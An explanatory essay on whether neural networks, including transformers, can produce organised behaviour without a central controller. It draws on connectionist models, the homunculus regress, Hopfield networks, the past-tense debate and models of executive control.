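# Whether a neural network's behaviour can be explained without a central controller

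## Background: units, distributed representation and the homunculus

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the connections between them. Training, not a programmer, sets the strengths of those connections. Such networks recognise faces, play board games and, in the form of language models, hold conversations and write working software. Their behaviour is organised and often looks purposeful, even though no engineer wrote a part that directs the rest. For example, a language model debugging a program can form a guess about the fault, run a test, and drop the guess if the test rules it out.

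Psychologists and philosophers met the same puzzle earlier in the brain, which also has billions of small parts and no obvious central controller. The puzzle combines the question of whether explaining purposeful behaviour requires a central controller with the question of whether a given network has one. A particular network might have a controller even if purposeful behaviour is possible without one.

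### How a network computes

The basic element is a *unit*. It takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the *weight* of the connection that carries it (the weight is just the strength of the connection), adds up the results, and passes on one number that depends on the total:

$$a_i = F\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of a sending unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $i$, and $F$ is a fixed function, such as a threshold that gives 1 when the total input is high enough and 0 otherwise. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. For example, suppose a unit receives input from three others through weights of +6, −5 and −2, and switches on when its total input passes 3. If the first and third senders are on, the total is 4 and the unit switches on. If the second sender is also on, the total is −1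 and the unit switches off.

Engineers usually stack units in layers. Input units take numbers from outside the network, output units send numbers out, and hidden units, in between, connect only to other units. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of a book that treats such networks as models of human thought, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986) base their theory mainly on the interactions among these units. In the next chapter, they state bluntly that "there is no executive or other overseer."

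The weights typically begin as random numbers. A training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls finding the right weights the central goal of connectionist research (connectionism is the older name for this approach to the mind). After training, the weights store what the network has learned, while its activity is a temporary state produced by the current input. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, insist on this distinction because people often speak as if a pattern of activity were the knowledge itself. Anyone looking for a controller could therefore look in the patterns of activity or in the fixed weights that determine which patterns can arise.

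### The transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are *transformers*, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through the layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call each token's running vector its *residual stream*, and they commonly credit the picture of the stream as a shared channel to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

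A layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, carries information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head computes a *query* from the current token, which encodes the sort of information that is relevant there, and a *key* from each token in the context, which encodes the sort of information that token can provide. Comparing the query with a key gives a score. The head then takes a *value* from each of those tokens, weights it by the token's score, and adds the sum of the weighted values to the current stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a text about visiting "Aunt Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, a type of head called an induction head can pick out the word that followed it last time and so make "Sally" the likely continuation.

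The layer's other part, the *multi-layer perceptron*, is a small network of plain weighted-sum units that works on one token's stream at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the research, says that, roughly, attention routes information and the perceptrons often transform it or retrieve facts. Both parts only add to the stream, so its state at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. This property, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats as critical for analysis, lets a researcher subtract one part's contribution and see what changes.

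Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, but the stream is a channel and does no computing of its own. Attention heads are more like selectors, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them routers, but every layer has many heads, and each scores tokens by its own learned matching rule. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the network as two kinds of highway, with residual streams running up through the layers and attention streams running across the text. That description includes no central controller, but the architecture alone can't show whether training turns some part of the network into one.

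### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way for a network to represent a set of items is to give each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a *local representation*. In a *distributed representation*, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

Take four units that can be on or off. As a local code they can name four items. As patterns they can name up to sixteen, from all off to all on. With twenty units the gap is twenty items against more than a million. Hinton and colleagues explain the waste in terms of information: an on/off unit carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if it is on half the time, whereas a unit with a single item to its name is nearly always off. (Networks can also pack in more features than they have units,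 by letting the patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition.)

Sharing units also makes the network generalise, which matters more for behaviour. Suppose the pattern for chimpanzees is 1110 and the pattern for gorillas is 1101, and the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning strengthens the connections from the three active chimpanzee units to a "likes onions" unit, say by 1 each. The chimpanzee pattern then gives that unit a total of 3, and the gorilla pattern gives it 2, although the network was taught nothing about gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans, which share the first two units, dislike onions, the connections from those two units weaken. The liking for onions then depends on the third unit, which sets chimpanzees apart. The network generalises and then stops doing so without containing any explicit rule about apes. The animals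 and the onions come from Hinton and colleagues; the numbers are illustrative.

One drawback of distributed representation is that activating the chimpanzee and gorilla patterns together gives 1111, which might be the pattern for something else. Hinton and colleagues get round this by giving different roles to different groups of units, so that one group represents whoever does the liking and another represents whatever they like. Each group has a fixed place, but each item is spread over all the units in its group. They describe the arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Anyone who claims that a function is "spread out" or "in one place" therefore needs to say at what scale.

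For some kinds of feature, spreading a representation over many units makes it more precise. Hinton and colleagues consider units that each respond to a zone of possible features, and compare small zones with large overlapping ones. For a feature that varies in six ways, such as an edge with a position and an orientation in space, doubling the radius of every zone makes the code 32 times more accurate along any one line. Each unit becomes less specific, but more zone boundaries cross any given line, so the combination of active units changes more often along it. The larger zones help only while few features are present at once.

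The distinction between local and distributed codes is less clean than the definitions suggest. Plaut and McClelland point to a model of reading in which some units stand for letters in given positions. That layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, prefers another test: a unit is local if an observer can interpret it without knowing what the other units are doing. By that test he finds local coding throughout the brain, and he cites a neuron in one patient that fired for seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not for pictures of other actresses. Plaut and McClelland, replying to an earlier argument of the same type, object that a neuron that responds to one picture in a test set might respond to many others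 outside it. This objection is hard to answer because no experiment can test a neuron with every possible stimulus. They report one estimate that each neuron in the region in question may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects.

Finding that a network represents concepts with single units, or with patterns over many units, would not reveal a controller. A unit that represents one actress does not direct anything, and a controller could itself be a pattern over thousands of units.

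### The homunculus regress

A *homunculus*, Latin for "little man", is an inner agent with the same ability that a theory is meant to explain. An example is the theory that a person sees a tree because the eyes send a picture to the brain, where something looks at it. That something must itself be able to see. If its sight needs the same kind of explanation, there has to be another viewer inside it, and so on without end. If its sight needs no explanation, then neither did the person's, and the theory was unnecessary. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* reproduces a version by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a little man with full human vision watches a little screen, and so needs a smaller man with a smaller screen inside his own head.

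The philosopher Anthony Kenny coined the name "homunculus fallacy", but Balderas Rosas (2014) recounts in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that Descartes had already warned his readers against imagining a second pair of eyes in the brain that looks at the images from the retina. Descartes then undermined his warning by suggesting that the soul might look at them. Balderas Rosas separates three complaints made under the name "homunculus fallacy": that the theorist applies to a part a word that fits only the whole person, that the explanation is empty, and that the inner spectator brings in a mind separate from the body. The regress concerns the second complaint.

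The argument applies to deciding as well as seeing. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about systems theory, applies it to the picture of the mind as a control centre, in which a person inside surveys the situation and issues directions. This picture doesn't explain how a person reasons, because the person inside must already be able to reason. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, compares this picture to the theory that a clock can work only if it has a smaller clock inside. He also asks why people would have such complicated brains around a hidden core if the core did the work.

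The homunculus objection counts against explaining behaviour by a controller whose own workings are left unexplained, but a system can still have controlling parts. A thermostat controls a boiler without starting a regress, because a metal strip that bends as it warms explains how the thermostat works. No transistor in a computer chip oversees the others, yet the chip can run a scheduler, a short program that determines which task goes next. So it is a bad argument to say that a network has no inner controller because such a controller would be a homunculus. It is just as bad to find a controlling part in a network and treat the behaviour as explained when nobody has said how that part works.

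### What would count as a controller

A *central controller* is a single part of a system that has access to what the other parts represent, selects what the system does, and has the other parts carry out its selection. People usually expect it to keep to a purpose as well. An experimenter can test for each of these four properties separately.

*Access* means that the suspected controller takes in what other parts of the network represent. A researcher can test for it by changing a representation elsewhere in the network and checking whether activity in the suspected controller also changes.

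*Selection by comparing outcomes* requires a part of the network to represent what each option would lead to and favour one on that basis. Choosing an action is not enough, since a fixed table of responses can also do that. An experiment can test for this kind of selection by changing what an action leads to while keeping the present scene the same. If the part selects this way and has information about the change, its choice should shift without further trial and error.

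Calling a controller "central" adds the condition that control is *concentrated* in one place. If control sits in a small part of the network, removing that part (an *ablation*) should severely disrupt the coordination of behaviour but leave the separate skills intact. If control is spread out, removing any small part should do only a little damage.

*Constancy of aim* is visible only across situations. Testing for it means blocking the usual route, moving the goal or rewording the request, then checking whether the behaviour still heads for the same result. A system with many narrow habits can appear to pursue a single aim in the setting that shaped those habits, but stop doing so consistently in other settings.

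The marks don't have to occur together. A thermostat is concentrated in one place and keeps to one aim, but it reads a single number and doesn't compare outcomes. A chess program can compare the outcomes of millions of moves but has no aim outside the game. A committee can choose between plans by vote without any one member being in charge. The residual stream gives many parts of a network access to shared information but doesn't select anything. A network could score high on some marks and low on others, and a yes or no answer about whether it has a controller would then leave out most of what there is to know.

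Three views divide the field. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton hold that many simple interacting units are enough to produce organised behaviour, and that scripts, rules and plans are approximate descriptions of what the units do together. Dennett holds that control is real but is carried out by simpler parts, which are themselves made of still simpler ones. *Reductionism ad absurdum*, a hostile critique, traces his scheme to one that Attneave published in 1961. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training can produce a planner inside a network, called a *learned optimiser*, which searches among options according to its own objective.

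## The view that many simple units suffice

The researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s held that organised thought does not need a central controller. Suri and McClelland restate this case for general readers in *The Emergent Mind* (2025). Their "central proposal", as quoted by Science and Culture, is that "thinking emerges from components that themselves cannot think."

An ability is *emergent* if a system has it but none of the system's components do. McClelland (2010) reports this as a common definition, and cites an older contrast between emergence and results that are just the sum of the forces at work. Science and Culture distinguishes weak emergence, in which the parts and their interactions fully explain the result, from strong emergence, in which something new appears with powers of its own. It interprets the book's examples as leaning towards weak emergence. That interpretation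 makes the proposal testable, because its supporters can build the units, write down every weight and see whether the ability appears.

In KQED's *How Intelligence*, a radio discussion of the book, Suri describes someone who gets up and goes to the refrigerator. Through experience, cells that detect thirst have become connected to cells that start the walk. Boredom or a basketball game on television can also contribute, and these influences together produce the action. The person then explains it by saying "I'm thirsty". In the same discussion, McClelland rejects the homunculus but accepts that there is control, which he attributes to a network of brain areas working together rather than to one module in the frontal lobes.

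The refrigerator example is only an illustration, and nobody has traced the cells it describes. The evidence for the view comes from small artificial networks in which a researcher can follow every step.

### A network that restores a damaged memory

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether memory could arise collectively from many simple neurons, as a magnet's stable domains arise from its atoms. He wanted a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. For example, it should return the full reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier when given "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally even when the name is misspelled as "Vannier".

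In a Hopfield network every unit connects to every other, and the weight is the same in both directions. Hopfield mostly used units with states 1 and 0, but the arithmetic is easier in a version he also describes, where the states are +1 and −1. To store a pattern $p$, the experimenter sets

$$w_{ij} = p_i\,p_j \quad (i \neq j), \qquad w_{ii} = 0$$

Two units that have the same state in the pattern get a weight of +1 between them, and two that have different states get −1. To store several patterns, the experimenter adds up the weights from each pattern.

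In a network of four units with the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), units 1 and 3 have the same value, and so do units 2 and 4, so those two pairs have weights of +1. The other four pairs have weights of −1. Flipping unit 1 gives the damaged state (−1, −1, +1, −1). When a unit updates, it adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

| Unit | Present state | Weighted inputs from the other three | Total | New state |
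|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 +1 +1 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 −1 −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 +1 +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 −1 −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only unit 1 has a total that disagrees with its state. The units update one at a time in random order, without a clock to synchronise them. Whichever unit updates first, only unit 1 changes, which restores the pattern.

Hopfield describes the whole network's progress with a quantity he calls energy, by analogy with physics:

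$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the present state of unit $i$. The four-unit network has six pairs of units. Each pair adds −1 to the energy $E$ if its two units match the relation their weight favours, and +1 if they don't. In the stored pattern all six pairs match, so $E = -6$. In the damaged state the three pairs that include unit 1 don't match and the other three do, so $E = 0$. When unit 1 flips back, the energy falls from 0 to −6.

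The energy can never rise. A change of $\Delta s_i$ in one unit changes the energy by $-\Delta s_i$ times that unit's total input, and the update rule only ever moves a unit in the direction of its total. The network has a limited number of states, so it must eventually stop. (This proof needs the weights to be the same in both directions. Hopfield also tried random weights without that restriction on 30 units. Most runs still reached a stable state, while a few cycled or wandered among similar states.)

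No unit stores or reads the whole pattern. Unit 1, for example, receives three signals and compares their sum with zero. The energy is an observer's summary of what the units do, and no unit computes it. Yet the network returns to the same end state from each of four different one-unit errors, a small example of the consistent pursuit of a goal that people associate with a controller.

The network can also select between two end states without a controller. The mirror image of the stored pattern, (−1, +1, −1, +1), fits the same weights and also has an energy of −6. Flipping units 1 and 2 of the original gives a state equally far from both. From there, the network recovers the original if unit 1 or 2 happens to update first, and ends in the mirror image if unit 3 or 4 does. Hopfield found similar behaviour in larger networks, where an ambiguous start led to a statistical choice among the memories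 it most resembled. This is selection only in a very minimal sense, because nothing in the network represents the two end states beforehand and prefers one.

The larger simulations also showed the method's limits. With five memories in 30 units, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time if no more than five units were wrong at the start. From completely random starts, about 10 per cent of runs ended in stable states that matched no stored memory. A network of 100 units recalled five memories almost perfectly, but with fifteen, about half of them drifted to quite different states. Adding memories well beyond that limit made all of them irretrievable, unless the network had some way to forget old ones.

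In *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function*, Nadeau (2020) applies the idea of settling to the brain. He treats each concept as a stable state that a population of neurons settles into, with similar concepts as neighbouring states inside a larger basin. Damage should eliminate the small basins of unusual concepts first, so a patient would call a donkey a horse, or just an animal, or fail to name it. Nadeau reports that simulated networks make these errors, as do patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings. He is a committed advocate of the approach and says he presents it with little qualification. The errors still give it some support, because a dictionary with one entry per animal would be more likely to lose entries than to replace unusual animals with typical ones.

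### Rule-like behaviour without stored rules

The controller linguists had in mind was more like a rulebook than a person. English speakers form past tenses so regularly that many researchers thought the brain must store the rule "add -ed" and apply it.

The best evidence for such a rule comes from how children learn the past tense. At first they use a few common past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "went" and "came", and get them right. Later they start to say "goed" or "comed", which they have probably never heard from an adult, and they can also produce "ricked" from an invented verb "rick". Eventually they return to the correct irregular forms. In the middle stage, children seem to have found the rule and to be applying it too widely.

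Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network that goes through the same stages with no rule inside it. It has 460 input units for the sound of the verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each input unit connects directly to each output unit, with no hidden layer. Each unit stands for a combination of three sound features, one from a sound in the word and one from each of the sounds before and after it.

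They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten passes the network did well on all ten. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on the whole set for 190 more passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once, and for about twenty passes the network favoured forms like "comed" over forms like "came". It then slowly returned to favouring the correct forms, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

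Rumelhart and McClelland use a toy network of eight inputs and eight outputs to show why this happens. Every input pattern has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and one from 7 to 8. The rule is to keep the first two active units and swap 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

The network first trained on the exception, 1-4-7, and a single regular pattern, and it learned both fairly well. Then it trained on all eighteen patterns, and after ten rounds it was swapping the last unit of the exception too. Eight of the nine patterns that contain unit 7 require the swap, so together they had more effect than the exception on the weights that all nine shared. Once the network had nearly stopped making mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections came from the exception. The weights from units 1 and 4 then grew until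 they could override the swap for 1-4-7 alone.

Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the verb network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set. It got more than 90 per cent of the sound features right. When they let it produce any string of sounds, the correct form was among its strong responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", although in each case a regularised form competed. It also produced some forms that no child is likely to say, such as "membled" for "mail".

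No part of this network classifies verbs as regular or irregular. The same weights handle "walk", "go" and an invented verb, each in a single pass. Rumelhart and McClelland don't deny that the rule describes the result. They compare the result to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from the forces between compressed balls of wax, though nothing in the wax specifies that shape.

Their earlier model of reading gives a better reason to think that such rules are only approximate. People identify letters more accurately in strings that look like English words. The model showed the same advantage with units for letters and words but no spelling rules, so people may not need to consult spelling rules either. The advantage was also as large for SLNT, which no English spelling rule allows, as for SLET. Human readers show the same pattern, so the network predicted their behaviour better than a stored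 spelling rule would have.

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), examined the past-tense model in detail and rejected its conclusion. They praised the model for making precise predictions, but found that it can't represent certain words, can learn rules that no human language has, and doesn't master the English past tense, the task it was assigned. They also held that it explains the "bringed" stage wrongly. This last criticism is damaging because the dip depends on the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland moved abruptly from ten verbs to 420. They admit that this exaggerates what happens to a child, but reply that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

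In Pinker's later theory, a memory stores irregular past-tense forms, and a rule applies whenever the memory returns nothing. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), drew three predictions from this theory: children should acquire the rule suddenly, it should apply to every verb regardless of sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disable the rule without disabling the memory.

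They found the evidence against all three. The records of all three children in the study fit a gradual rise in the marking of regular past tenses over about a year. One child, Adam, had seemed to go from never marking them to always marking them within three months, but the 100 per cent figure rested on eight observations. Meaning also affected the past tense given to the invented verb "frink". Adults tended to say "frank" when the context suggested drinking, and were more likely to say "frinked" when it suggested blinking.

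The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. One patient produced 69 per cent of irregular forms correctly but only 20 per cent of regular ones, as if the rule for regular forms had been damaged. McClelland and Patterson point out that the regular forms in that test ended in longer consonant clusters, so they were harder to say.

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back on the past-tense dispute after 25 years, write that it isn't clear who won. Even if Pinker's side had won, it would have established little more than a rule and a memory in the mind. Neither has access to what the rest of the mind represents, and neither compares the outcomes of different actions. The dispute is about how much structure there is within a skill. Its useful result for the question of a controller is narrower, namely that regular behaviour, even in new cases, doesn't show that anything inside is consulting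 a rule.

### Whether a network can explain systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised an objection that doesn't depend on the details of any one model. A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Human thought in general seems to have this property, called *systematicity*.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain it by supposing that thoughts are built like sentences. They call this system of inner sentences a *language of thought*. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes their principle that the meaning of a complex thought depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are put together. A mind that builds "John loves Mary" out of three parts can also build "Mary loves John" from the same parts.

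If a network has one unit for each thought, training could easily give it a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". If it instead has one unit each for John, loving and Mary, both thoughts turn on the same three units, so the network can't distinguish them. Hinton and colleagues proposed separate groups of units for separate roles, which solves this problem because John is active in the lover group in one thought and in the loved group in the other. But the two groups have different weights, so a network trained only on examples of John as the lover might have learned nothing useful about John as someone who is loved.

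According to this objection, a network could be systematic but could equally well not be, depending on its weights, so the systematicity of human minds looks like luck. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, they don't have an adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have only described the hardware on which Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory runs.

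For decades the experiments favoured the objectors. Lake and Baroni reported in 2018 that networks trained on simple commands could carry out "walk twice" but not "jump twice" if "jump" had appeared only by itself in training. Their 2023 paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported a different result. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small invented languages. In one of these, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times, so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. They gave the network a few examples from each language, then tested it on new combinations of the same words. Because the meanings changed with every language, the network could succeed only by working them out from the examples and recombining them.

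After this training, the network did about as well as people on tests of the same kind and made some of the same mistakes. It failed on some other tests, including one that required longer outputs than those in its training.

Later work suggests that the special training isn't always necessary. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts when they had enough units and data, provided the training tasks covered the possible combinations well. When a network succeeded, a weighted sum of its hidden activity was enough to recover the separate parts of the task.

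These results make it hard to maintain that networks of simple units can't recombine what they have learned. They go less far towards meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a theory on which systematicity has to occur. The 2018 and 2023 networks were all made of simple units, and whether they generalised depended on how they were trained. A connectionist can accept this and say that people are systematic for the same reason, because they grow up with a language that constantly recombines its words. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes systematicity a result of upbringing, and children need far less practice than these networks.

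The recoverable parts that Redhardt and colleagues found also bear on the second half of the dilemma. A network that keeps John, loving and Mary separable in its activity has something like the constituents that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. Whether this counts as a language of thought depends on how strictly one defines the term, since recovering the parts doesn't show that they work in the network as words do in a sentence. Even a full language of thought wouldn't be a central controller, because inner sentences are a format for representing things, and a mind could have them without any single part that selects what the mind does.

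### From possible to actual

The models show that a network can repair a memory, settle on one of two memories, extend a pattern to new verbs and, with suitable training, recombine words it has just learned. The networks in the first three cases are small and simple enough for anyone to check that no part directs the others. These abilities are therefore no evidence of a controller when they appear in another system.

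The simplicity of a network's units doesn't rule out a central controller, just as the simplicity of transistors doesn't rule out a scheduler in a chip. Pinker and Prince make the same point about rules, which are also hard to find in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems. The past-tense model has little room for a controller, since signals cross only a single layer of weights. A transformer has much more room because it has many layers and can read its own earlier output as it continues.

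The existing models also leave out some of what people most want a controller to explain, such as how thought comes to seem so coherent. In *The Emergent Mind*, a Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast episode about the book, McClelland says researchers don't yet fully understand this. He suspects that the parts of a thought hold each other in place, much as the letters and the word do in his model of reading, but says he hasn't been able to work out completely how to build this.

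Goals are a second gap. Suri and McClelland, in *The Science of Emergence*, write that present AI systems seem to be driven by their inputs, whereas people act from goals. A Hopfield network returns to a pattern that Hopfield wrote into its weights, and the past-tense network imitates forms that its trainers supplied. Neither has to keep a goal while choosing among ways to reach it. The contrast with people is less sharp for a language model that keeps working on one bug through many failed attempts, although a user gave it that task. Suri and McClelland see nothing about goals that would stop machines from developing their own, and they think flexible AI will need them.

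## The view that control is real but is done by simpler parts

It is usually easier to say that one part of a system picks a goal and another finds the means than to describe a choice unit by unit. But this puts agents inside the agent, which the homunculus objection warns against. The psychologist Fred Attneave thought the warning went too far. He wrote that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (*In Defense of Homunculi*, 1961, quoted in *Reductionism ad absurdum*). One homunculus can even contain another, if the outer one has some functions the inner one lacks. Attneave also supposed that every behaviour has at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, so a brain could have as many homunculi as it has coherent behaviours.

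Dennett developed the idea in *Brainstorms* (1978), using the computer programmer as his model. A programmer who wants a machine to understand something splits the task into smaller ones, such as recognising one thing and ignoring another, and imagines a worker, or homunculus, for each. The programmer keeps splitting the tasks until each worker only has to pick the larger of two numbers and can be replaced by a machine. Dennett calls this *discharging* the homunculi, and he accepts that a theory with any undischarged homunculi is circular or leads to a regress.

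The philosopher William Lycan defended a version of this view called homuncular functionalism. He added that no single level separates the parts that perform tasks from the hardware that implements them. A psychologist treats a neuron as hardware, but a cell biologist treats it as an organised system whose parts have their own functions.

### How smaller agents stop the regress

The regress arises only if the inner agent has the same ability as the whole. If the little man at his screen has only some of a person's visual abilities, explaining him is easier than explaining the person.

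A simple chess program shows how an explanation of control can end without reaching another controller. To choose a move, the program uses one routine to list the legal moves, another to score the position each move leads to, and a third to find the highest score. None of these routines can play chess, so there is no smaller chess player inside the program left to explain. Finding the highest of 30 scores takes 29 comparisons between two numbers. The machine compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which takes a few logic gates. Each gate works because voltages switch its transistors on and off.

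A series of agents can get simpler at each step and still never end, but Attneave's condition prevents this. If a system has ten functions, and each agent has at least one function that the next smaller agent lacks, the series can contain at most ten agents. The last agent then needs a physical explanation of how it works.

The connections between the parts need explaining too. If an intelligent manager decides which part receives which input, the explanation still relies on a homunculus. In the chess program, the fixed order of the instructions determines this instead.

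The argument shows that an explanation by inner agents can end, but not that any particular one does. If the routine that scores positions just counts the pieces, it is easy to explain without another inner agent. In a strong modern program, the routine is a trained neural network, which remains an unexplained agent until somebody finds out how it scores positions.

*Controlled hierarchical filtering* (2003), a model of how the cortex processes the senses, avoids the regress in another way. The regress starts from the assumption that an internal representation means nothing until something interprets it. The model instead requires the input to make sense, which it does through a loop that reconstructs the input from the representation. The model tests a representation by whether it can reproduce the input, so nothing inside has to read it. This removes the need for an inner viewer in perception,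 but it doesn't by itself explain how a system selects what to do.

### Pandemonium and the Society of Mind

Oliver Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) is an early design for a recogniser made of simple agents, which he called demons. One layer of demons holds the image. The next layer looks for features, such as a horizontal bar. Each "cognitive demon" in the layer above stands for one possible answer, adds up the evidence for it and shouts louder the more it finds. A decision demon then picks the answer whose demon is shouting loudest.

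Suppose the feature demons count bars, vertical strokes and slanted strokes, and the image is a capital A, which has one bar, no vertical strokes and two slanted strokes. The weights in this example are illustrative.

| Cognitive demon | Weight for bars | Weight for verticals | Weight for slanted strokes | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| V | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 + 0 + 2 = 1 |
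| H | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

The decision demon makes the final choice, here A, but its job is one of the easiest in the system. It compares three numbers and needs no information about letters. A designer can remove it by having each cognitive demon inhibit the others, so that the most active one suppresses the rest. Selfridge also wanted the system to learn the weights, so that a designer need not know in advance how much each feature matters.

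Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends this approach from recognition to action. His main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on Add, which turns on Find, Get and Put, and those turn on still simpler agents for seeing and grasping. Builder by itself is only a switch that turns other agents on and off, but together with everything it switches on, it can build towers. Minsky calls the switch an *agent* and the whole organisation an *agency*.

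Minsky also explains how such a society could settle conflicts without a judge, and without any agent having to understand them. While the child plays, Builder may conflict with Wrecker, whose job is to knock the tower down. Both work under an agent called Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. The longer the agents under Play conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals, so a long conflict over the tower may end with the child leaving to eat.

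Minsky's *The Society of Mind* is a collection of proposals, and it is easy to explain almost any behaviour with a story about agents like Builder. The proposals can be tested only once somebody specifies the agents well enough to run them as a program.

### Replacing psychology's central executive

Psychologists also relied on a homunculus that they had not explained in terms of simpler parts. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Their model had separate stores for speech and images, and a "central executive" that directed them. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, complained in 1980 that psychologists had merely renamed the homunculus the executive.

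Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver took up the complaint in 2000, in a chapter called *Banishing the Control Homunculus*. They wanted researchers to split control into separate functions and find out how each works. *Reductionism ad absurdum* quotes their caution that it remained to be seen whether the homunculus would prove to be "merely fractionated or completely dissolved". A fractionated homunculus would be several smaller controllers, which is no progress unless researchers can explain them.

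In 2007, Thomas Hazy, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly tried to explain control without a central controller, using a computer model. In their model, the prefrontal cortex stores information and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gates to that store. A stored item is protected until its gate opens and lets the current item overwrite it.

One of the test tasks shows why gates matter. Digits and letters appear one at a time. The target is A followed by X if the last digit was 1, and B followed by Y if it was 2. In the sequence 1-A-X-B-Y, the X completes a target but the Y doesn't, because the last digit was 1. The model therefore has to keep the digit while it replaces the letters, which requires separate gates for separate parts of the store.

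The gates learn which items matter without explicit instruction. A signal modelled on dopamine strengthens the connections that produced the recent gate settings when the model does better than it predicted, and weakens them when it does worse. With practice, the gates come to store the digit and protect it. This learned habit falls short of selection by comparing outcomes, because the trained gates respond to the present input without working out what would happen if the digit were lost.

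In *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026), van Gils, Sommers and colleagues respond to two criticisms from Monsell and Driver. The first is that theories of executive control don't explain how neurons carry it out, and the second is that a single commander is hard to reconcile with a brain in which many areas contribute to control. They respond with a simulated network that has a small memory and four control neurons. One neuron signals that the input is new, one that it matches an existing memory, and one that it is ambiguous. The fourth shuts the memory down between sentences.

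Suppose the network receives the equivalent of "a big blue square" and "a small blue triangle". For each description, the novelty neuron boosts the memory neurons that are still unused. These inhibit one another until one wins, with random noise breaking the tie. The connections between the winner and the active attributes then strengthen quickly, so one memory neuron links big, blue and square, and another links small, blue and triangle.

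The word "blue" now matches both memories, and the competition would choose between them more or less arbitrarily. To prevent this, every memory has a second neuron in a separate pool without mutual inhibition. When two neurons in this pool are active together, they switch on the ambiguity neuron, which holds back the competition in the first pool. If the next word is "big", only one memory fits and the network answers "square". A threshold and some inhibition thus make the network wait for more information before committing, which people might expect to require an executive.

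The complete network got more than 95 per cent of trials right on each of 14 tasks. Van Gils and colleagues then disconnected one part at a time.

| Disconnected control neuron | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Could no longer tell apart two memories with a shared attribute |
| Suppression | Merged separate memories into one |
| Novelty | Failed every task, because it stored nothing new |
| Existing memory | No loss on any task |

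The ambiguity result is close to what we would expect if control were concentrated, since the network could still store and recall single memories but couldn't coordinate similar ones. The novelty result is less informative, because a network that stores nothing fails every memory test, whether the missing part was a controller or just a necessary step.

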